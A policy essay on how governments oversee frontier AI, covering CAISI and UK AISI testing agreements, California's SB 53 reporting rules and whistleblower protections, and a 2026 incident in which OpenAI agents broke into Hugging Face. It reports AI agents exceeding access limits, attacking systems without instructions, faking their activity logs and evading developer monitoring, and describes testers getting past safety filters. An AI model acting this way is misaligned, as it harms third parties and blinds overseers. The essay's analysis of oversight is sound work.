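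AI overseers also lack common measures. The figure of 31 open findings was alarming because reviewers could compare it with the figures for similar banks. Each frontier developer writes its own safety framework, so a "high" cyber risk at one company may not mean the same at another. Bank stress testers can also estimate losses from decades of records on loan defaults and house prices. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems attacking power grids or escaping human control, so the result of an AI stress test would depend heavily on the scenario chosen. Europe's officials left out the scenario they found too damaging to consider, and a government that badly wants its AI industry to win would be similarly tempted.

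The best argument for secrecy in bank supervision is that disclosure could start a run, but this argument is weak for AI. A run can destroy a sound bank in two days because the bank can't sell its loans fast enough to pay everyone. Customers who leave an AI company after a bad test result cost it revenue, but they don't make its model more dangerous. AI overseers have a different reason for secrecy, because attackers could use the details of a flaw or a test. That reason doesn't justify withholding how many problems an agency has found or how long they have gone unfixed. The Fed publishes totals of open findings across groups of banks without naming individual banks. CAISI could do the same, although there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company was responsible.

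Goldstein and Sapra's distinction between a test's methods and the facts about a bank would suit the NSA's benchmark. The agency could keep its questions secret and still publish which abilities it measured and what it concluded about each model. Under Executive Order 14409, outsiders have no right to see the list of abilities or the conclusions.

Takáts's problem will arise only if developers file a lot of reports. A legislature that punishes missed reports heavily should expect companies' lawyers to send in everything, including crashes and false alarms. Requiring companies to rank reports by seriousness would help, as would having inspectors check the rankings, but checking requires staff and the right to enter companies' premises.

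Two features of bank law would be easy to copy for AI. A developer that gives CAISSI a memo from its lawyers will probably lose the right to withhold it from people who sue the company, because the 2006 protection covers only banks and their regulators. Congress could extend that protection to AI testing, which would make it safer for companies to show officials their internal doubts. Congress could also require a public review after any serious AI incident, as it does after a costly bank failure.

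## Testing agreements between AI developers and governments

Government testers of AI models see only what a developer has agreed to show them, whereas bank examiners can open any file they want. But the testers can attack the model themselves and tell the developer privately how they did it. In the United States, the agreements that allow this testing began as a safety project under President Biden and have become mainly a national security programme under President Trump.

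### How the American agreements developed

In August 2024 the unit now called CAISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the unit access to its major new models before and after release. The unit would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks and, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements.

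On 5 May 2026 CAISSI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were still taking part under updated terms. The 2024 announcement was about safety research, but the 2026 one is mostly about national security, and one of its stated aims is to help the government understand international competition in AI.

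A person familiar with the matter told Axios (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*) that officials instructed CAISI to take down the May announcement soon after it went up, while the White House was working on what became Executive Order 14409. The order gave CAISI no role, but by October Reuters described the unit as playing a part in the voluntary testing framework that came out of it.

### What happens in a test

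Testing often begins before a product is finished. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, so that the testers could learn how it worked before they attacked the released version. Anthropic let American and British testers try prototypes of its safeguards.

Testers learn more from having an unfiltered version of the model as well as the public one. Suppose they ask the public version for help with an attack 100 times and get useful help 3 times. They can't tell whether the model is rarely able to help or the company's filter blocks nearly all the useful answers. If they then ask the unfiltered version 100 times and get useful help 60 times, they learn that the model is dangerous and that the filter lets through about one useful answer in 20. This matters because the company's own staff may use the model without the filter, and so could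 anyone who steals the weights.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts they can make. If each attempt on the public version independently has a 3 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company bans the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Bans would slow testers down too, so OpenAI switched them off for British testers in 2025. Testers with this help will find weaknesses that most real attackers would not.

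Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISSI convenes to address national security concerns about AI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. There, a weapons specialist can compare a model's answers with secret information that she could not bring to a company's office. But she may be unable to tell the company's uncleared staff which answer was too accurate, so they could learn that there is a problem without learning exactly where it is.

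CAISI then reports what it found to the developer, which decides what to change. If the testers still have access, they can attack the revised version too.

NIST's announcements summarise the agreements but do not include their full text. The table compares what the announcements reveal with what an overseer outside CAISI would still want to know.

| Subject | What is public | What the announcements leave out |
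|---|---|---|
| Timing | Testers have access before and after release | How long before, and whether the company must wait for results |
| Models | Major new models, often with reduced safeguards, including some that remain unreleased | Whether companies have to submit models that only their staff use |
| Testers | Evaluators from across government may take part | Which agencies send them, and what they may keep |
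| Findings | Developers receive feedback | Who else may see it, and whether a developer can stop publication |
| Renegotiation | The terms reflect the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's directives | Which clauses changed |
| Leaving | Companies take part voluntarily | How much notice they must give |

The missing terms on findings are probably the most important ones for Congress. If CAISI has promised companies not to share test results, a committee that asks for them may face a legal obstacle. If not, officials are choosing to withhold them.

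### What the American tests found

CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not say how many found serious problems.

The most detailed accounts of the results come from the companies. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. The team at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of misleading the AI itself, and this attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them.

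Anthropic asked American and British testers to attack its "constitutional classifiers", filters that check a model's conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found several ways past the filters, before and after the company released the models. One general method of evasion led the company to restructure the filters, because patching that method alone would have left similar ones open.

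CAISI published its own account two weeks later, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Its few short paragraphs say that CAISI identified security issues, and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The public therefore learned the results of a government test from the companies that were tested. The posts describe a fix for nearly every weakness they mention, and readers can't tell whether the testers reported others that the companies chose not to fix.

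CAISI has published some evaluations. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly released their tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. It later published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, which Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited in a letter to White House officials (Budd (2026)). Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission. American officials also have a much stronger interest in showing that Chinese models are insecure than in embarrassing an American company that sends them its models voluntarily.

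In June 2026 officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, though it was to continue its evaluations inside government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but not to withhold totals like those the Fed publishes for banks.

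### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it works with developers to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help companies make their systems more secure. OpenAI's account contains far more evidence about the second purpose.

From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards that OpenAI was building to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations, which helped them see why an attack had failed. The two sides met about once a week through the launches in July and August.

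The institute sent in more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed some of its software, corrected mistakes in how it enforced its rules, and retrained parts of its filters. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a general way past all the safeguards, and they set off many alerts that would probably have led to a ban in normal use. The system became harder to beat even as the testers learned more about it, which is good evidence that the safeguards had improved. OpenAI reports this as the institute's own view, and the institute pointed its readers to OpenAI's post.

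These repairs all concern outsiders who misuse or attack a product. Testing products in this way offers little protection against accidents inside a company. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements with CAISI in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### Limits of a voluntary channel

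CAISSI tests only companies that agree to take part, and Meta was not among the five partners that NIST named in May. Companies that have signed can still refuse its recommendations. In the published cases they did what the testers wanted, but most companies would want to fix a flaw that lets strangers take over a customer's session. A company would have more reason to refuse advice to postpone a profitable launch, and no outsider knows whether CAISSI has ever given such advice.

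The Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent agency, issued the June order that led Anthropic to switch off its new models, but it did not do so through the testing agreement. Sy and Hudgins called the move unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. It is not public whether CAISSI had tested the models or, if it had, what it concluded.

Several bills would make testing compulsory. OpenAI's policy blueprint would have CAISI test the most capable models, and OpenAI says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state could fully match the federal government's expertise and access. OpenAI may support CAISI because it has had a good experience with the testers. A company would also benefit if a tester that can't stop a launch replaced state regulators that might.

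Budd's letter shows how little of this reaches legislators. Budd, a senator who supports CAISSI's work, had to learn from a newspaper report that CAISSI had stopped publishing. He asked the White House to let it publish its research "to the extent possible", but did not ask to see the unpublished results himself. NIST's announcements mention feedback to companies and other agencies, but no reports to Congress.

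### Who CAISSI answers to

CAISI has had three heads in 2026. The administration reportedly pushed out the first, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days in April. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

The White House has meanwhile taken a larger role in running the unit. According to Reuters, in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage CAISSI with him: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three senior CAISSI officials who were due to move to the White House would report to them. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI officials answer informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement, or it may cover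 more of the staff.

A White House official defended the October move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions about AI. This is a serious argument. CAISSI can't stop a release, so its findings are more useful if they quickly reach somebody who can. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could also bring the unit more money and influence.

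Critics in the same article fear that officials will change or play down findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while CAISI publishes nothing. The written protections have also become weaker. The Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August, according to a letter to Lutnick from Senator Ron Wyden (Wyden (2026)). Wyden was mainly worried about the census and economic statistics, but he listed NIST among the bodies whose data people need to be able to trust. He also noted that a 2025 order by Trump still requires federal science to be free from conflicts of interest.

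Closer White House control of the testing unit could make companies less open. Anthropic says it has given government testers unprotected models, the design of its safeguards and a list of known weaknesses. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because, Gizmodo reports, the company would not let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic could reasonably decide to share less with a unit whose managers work in the White House. The agreements are voluntary and their text is private, so outsiders would not know if it did.

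CAISI also needs some independence from the companies, because its testers depend on them for access. A company that dislikes a harsh report can stop sending models.

### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), the administration wanted to make American systems secure before it allowed partners to see the models. A senior official also gave Politico a second reason: "Because they're American companies".

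Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. The companies were presumably free to refuse the White House's request, but after the June shutdown Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously.

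The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs American hospitals, officials will want to fix them before more people can use the model. But the British institute is a small group of government specialists who had tested the same companies' safeguards alongside CAISI the year before, so giving it access probably added little risk. Britain would have lost its early access to the models. Its institute has no legal power to demand them, and ministers would have had to wait for Washington to finish before their own experts could start.

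The request would also have removed a second opinion. The British institute is better funded than CAISSI and doesn't answer to the White House. If the two bodies test the same model and reach different conclusions, someone in government will at least know that the findings are disputed.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the request nor the reversal seems to have involved a new law, so the White House could end that access again just as easily.

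Cairncross's office made the request. Cairncross was also one of the officials who told CAISSI to stop publishing, and his office later refused to release the testing framework to Protect Democracy. He now has a say in how the American government tests models, what it publishes about them, and sometimes whether an ally can run its own tests.

### Testing a model compared with hearing about the results

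Direct testing can produce information that the company does not have. OpenAI could not have told the government about the attack on ChatGPT Agent, because it did not know that the two apparently harmless weaknesses were dangerous in combination until CAISI's team worked this out. In most of the economists' models, the sender knows the truth and may hide it. But if an official had asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT Agent had any serious flaws of this kind, the company could have answered honestly and still been wrong.

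Testing also protects overseers from exaggeration by developers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the leading companies have good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also economic incentives to "trumpet their capabilities". He thought this made it more important for the government to be able to evaluate the models itself.

Even careful tests can miss weaknesses. An attack that works on average once in 20 attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row, and testers who never think of the right kind of attack will miss the weakness however long they try.

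Testers still need the company to tell them things that no test of a model can reveal, such as the engineers' daily use in the water-plant example. Company disclosures can also improve the tests. Anthropic found that its documents helped testers to concentrate on promising targets "rather than searching blindly". It also let them see the scores its filters gave to each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. Long collaborations, it found, uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. The executive order's review of up to 30 days is likely to achieve much more if the testers already know the company's systems. A team that has never seen the company's work and receives no documents may spend most of the 30 days learning how the safeguards fit together.

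Only the testers get the full benefit of testing a model directly. CAISI has less reason than a company to slant its account of a test result, but CAISI's summary for a senator may still leave out a disagreement among its testers.

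## Confidential reports required by law, and disclosures by employees

Developers give government testers access to their models voluntarily. But since January 2026, California has required developers to report confidentially to the state on serious incidents and on the risks of models they use internally. The requirement is part of SB 53, which also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and protects some employees who go to the authorities themselves.

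### What developers must tell California in private

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. A large frontier developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the company notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. If engineers start using a new model the day after the company submits a summary, the state may hear nothing about its risks for three months, and the company could release the model before then.

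The law does not set a minimum standard for the summary or for the assessment behind it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to assess risks less often or less rigorously if it has to report only what it assesses. The published framework, which has to cover the risks of internal use, offers only limited protection against this because the company writes it.

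All frontier developers, including those too small to owe these summaries, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office does not have to review their reports.

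The law's penalties also apply to a large developer that fails to report, though only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that hid an incident would break the law but apparently owe no fine.

All of these reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the rules on who in government may see them differ.

| Report | Who in government may see it | Annual report from 2027 |
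|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risks | Staff with a specific need to know | None |
| Critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies | Anonymised totals |
| Employee's disclosure | The attorney general, who may pass it to the same bodies | Anonymised totals |

Before passing on an incident report or an employee's disclosure, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law has no similar provision for passing on the summaries of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security. A company's summary might describe a model that had begun deceiving its developers in ways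 too minor to count as an incident, and legislators might never hear of it.

Federal rules could also keep incident reports from reaching the state. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of SB 53's incident reporting, even if that rule requires reports only to the federal government.

### How the internal assessments became private

An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to publish their risk assessments for models they used internally. Legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases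 that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

Confidentiality has some advantages here. Publishing an assessment of an unreleased model can show competitors how far a company's research has progressed, and the redaction rule for published documents would not help much if the secret is that the model exists. Publication could also show attackers which safeguards a company's own staff work without. A company may be franker about a control failure when its customers won't hear about it, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. The concessions may also have helped the bill become law, since Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter one the year before.

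The state did not get much candour in exchange for confidentiality. It helps an overseer if the company uses it to say more, but SB 53 lets a company send a short summary that it could have published. The public lost the chance to compare one company's assessment with another's, or with what the company's employees say. Legislators could have allowed some comparison by requiring a redacted public version alongside a full confidential one.

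### Incidents that fall below the threshold

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

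The first three cover only cases in which somebody is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to tell California until somebody was hurt.

The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore have counted only under the fourth heading. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI's models had arguably deceived their developer and that the test had not been designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They doubted that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had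 faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive but does not remove the doubt about catastrophic risk.

The office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a sensible reason to exclude the theft of a payroll file, but it is less convincing for an incident in which AI models attacked another company without instructions, which is close to what the law's sponsors had worried about.

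The definition also requires a company to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk has risen before it knows whether to report, although officials need the report to start asking those questions. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, for example because a model did something unexpected or a security measure failed. This would produce many more reports, and banks' suspicious activity reports show how a broad duty can make the important ones hard to find. Arnold and Llerena would keep the extra reports short and require more demanding ones only for a narrower set of incidents.

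### What the state can do with a summary

A large developer that followed the default schedule should have sent California at least three summaries by December 2026. There seems to be no public evidence of how many arrived or what officials did with them. The Cal OES web page with the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no count. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the chair of a committee responsible for the law can't tell, confidentiality is keeping this information from legislators as well as competitors.

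Outsiders can notice when a public document is missing. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a company failed to send the state a summary, only the Office of Emergency Services would be likely to notice.

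Legislators prepared for the August hearing mostly with public information. The California Assembly's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), based its account of the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's announcement and a Politico article, and its account of similar incidents at Anthropic on the company's own post. It described SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out the deception category, the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt.

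The portal belongs to the office's cybersecurity centre, which shares information about threats and coordinates responses to attacks. Its staff would know how to handle a report that a model had found flaws in water-treatment software, but judging a company's argument that its model is unlikely to evade its engineers' control takes different expertise. The office has begun to hire people with that expertise, including Michael Chen, who joined after working on *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on carrying out SB 53. Another co-author has joined Anthropic, one of the companies the state competes with for such people.

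Even an expert reader who doubted a summary could do little about it. SB 53 does not let the office demand the full assessment, interview the people who wrote it or order a company to stop using a model. Officials can ask the company for more information, but it can decline. The attorney general can sue over a materially false statement, but needs some reason to suspect one.

California has acted on the Hugging Face break-in, apparently without help from this channel. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, Attorney General Rob Bonta then announced an investigation, and the state sued the company in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. Singer and colleagues say one thing California still has to fix is getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

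Newsom has since signed two laws that could provide more expert readers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029. An auditor checking whether a company follows its framework could presumably read the assessments behind its summaries. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the laws would add a separate Californian standard while national and international ones were still developing. On 18 September Newsom ordered his administration to carry out the new oversight laws faster, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026). In November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is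 getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so none of the three laws covers a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. New York's law is stricter in other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report, and the reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, which is used to handling confidential information about the companies it supervises.

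The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet this and other duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California | New York | European Union |
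|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |

The Code also asks for a confidential *model report* on each of these models, normally by the time the company puts the model on the European market. In it, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe its tests and safeguards. The report is much closer than California's summary to the file a bank examiner would read. The AI Office can use its powers to follow up a doubtful report, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

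The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it mostly doesn't cover a model kept inside an American laboratory. California's law does cover such models, and its summaries may be the only regular reports on them required by law, though they go to an agency with much weaker powers than the European regulator.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the Union that sign a confidentiality agreement. If the United States signed one, American officials might learn about an American company's model from the Commission.

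### Which employees the law protects

Employees may know what a company left out of its report, but they risk dismissal or a lawsuit if they speak up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies that stop certain employees from disclosing serious dangers, or to retaliate against them for doing so. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she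 wins.

These remedies are strong, but few people qualify for them. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill late in its passage, although companies often hire outsiders to test their models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these late changes. By contrast, the European Union's whistleblower rules also protect contractors and former staff, and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

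SB 53 probably covers the two testers who doubted the filter in the water-plant example, because their job is to assess risks. They must also reasonably believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The first ground is weak, because the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they could show that the company had broken a promise in its own framework, such as a promise to test its filters against skilled attackers before a release. If one of the testers worked for an outside firm, SB 53 would not protect her.

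Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its directors and officers at least once a quarter, except those accused in a report. This channel could have taken the testers' objection past the manager who overruled them, but it won't keep them anonymous if only two people ran the test.

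### What employees can add to an official report

An incident report under SB 53 would not have to mention earlier warnings, although they affect whether officials should treat an incident as bad luck or negligence. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* refers to media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. The outside investigators OpenAI invited did not settle the matter, because they agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the problem. An employee who had seen such a warning could tell the attorney general who sent it, when, and to whom.

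Employees have mostly spoken in public instead. According to Mission Local, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Legislators can see from the letter that the worry is widespread, but a prosecutor needs specifics, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a file. SB 53's new protection does not cover speaking to journalists or posting online, so an employee who wants protection has to take the details to officials, and the public may never hear them.

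Employees can also be wrong. A tester may not know that another team has already fixed the flaw she found, and someone who has just lost a promotion may describe an ordinary disagreement as a cover-up. Officials therefore need to check an employee's account against the company's records. SB 53 makes this harder by sending the company's summary to the Office of Emergency Services and the employee's disclosure to the attorney general. The attorney general may pass the disclosure on, but the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summary to people with a specific need to know. Nobody will be able to compare the two unless somebody decides that the attorney general's investigators qualify.

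## Three AI disclosures of 2026 compared

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, so officials learned about it in other ways. Later in the year, Anthropic told the government that a test model had filed visa applications by mistake, and Anthropic and OpenAI told it that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The cases differ in who noticed the problem, who heard about it first and what those people could do next.

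### Who learned about the Hugging Face break-in, and when

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intruders itself. It contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. The table combines that account with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

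| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were breaking limits on internet access | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents were behaving suspiciously | An automated alert |
| Before 20 July | The FBI | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Private report from Hugging Face |
| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's blog |
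| 21 July | The public | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI's website |
| By 23 July | Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser | The incident | Private briefing |
| 28 July | The public | The agents had also used accounts on other services | Update to OpenAI's post |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed warnings, and the agents had also broken into its own systems | Technical report |

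The first public account came quickly but left out much of what an overseer would want to know. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, one day after it made the connection. The announcement did not mention the warnings in May and June, which OpenAI may not have put together by then. Within days, executives at other AI companies demanded more detail. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

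That report showed that the warnings had not spread far within OpenAI either. The on-call staff who received the June alert decided the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and restarted its tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. An official who telephoned them on 6 July and got honest answers to every question would have heard about an outage and some repairs, but not why the May observations mattered.

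### A disputed date

Public accounts still differ on when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, which staff connected with Hugging Face the next day. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had worked it out on 16 July, after Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI replied that Reuters had made several mistakes but did not identify them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a third version, stating that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

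The versions differ by only a few days, but the difference matters to anyone judging OpenAI's safeguards. If the alert on 19 July exposed the agents, OpenAI's monitoring worked, but late. If staff found out by reading another company's blog, the monitoring may not have identified the attack at all. The date would also matter under any law that counts a reporting deadline from discovery.

### What the outside investigators could see

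OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers set out the terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

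OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their terms also excluded OpenAI's response, so they could not determine when the company knew. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records.

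Within these limits, the researchers had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what agents had done and how they had reasoned. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after the researchers sent private drafts that noted gaps in their evidence, it invited them back twice and supplied more data. OpenAI may have wanted a better answer, but a company also has reason to fill a gap that investigators are about to describe in public.

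In July, OpenAI said that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. The researchers later concluded that the models seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An overseer who designed rules around the July explanation would have misunderstood the motive.

METR also admitted to a conflict of interest that government testers share. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They say this influenced some judgements about wording and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can allow for this conflict because METR published it, but they can't do so for CAISI, whose agreements and recent findings are private.

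### Legislators relied on journalists

A White House official told Reuters on 23 July that Kratsios had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, Rozen reported. By 10 August the administration had still said very little in public about the agents, according to Rozen's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*.

Sam Altman was in Washington in the last week of July, and Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that he expected to meet officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, as well as legislators from both parties. At the end of that week Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to him asking for a briefing. If Altman briefed legislators during his visit, he either left out the two with the most direct responsibility or did not tell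 them enough. Ogles and Ramirez had also missed Anthropic's closed demonstration in May.

The letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites OpenAI's announcement and articles from WIRED, Reuters and Business Insider, all of them public. Its strongest criticism is that OpenAI seemingly failed to notice the attack while it was happening, which OpenAI's announcement had not made clear. The Reuters investigation it cites relied partly on unnamed sources.

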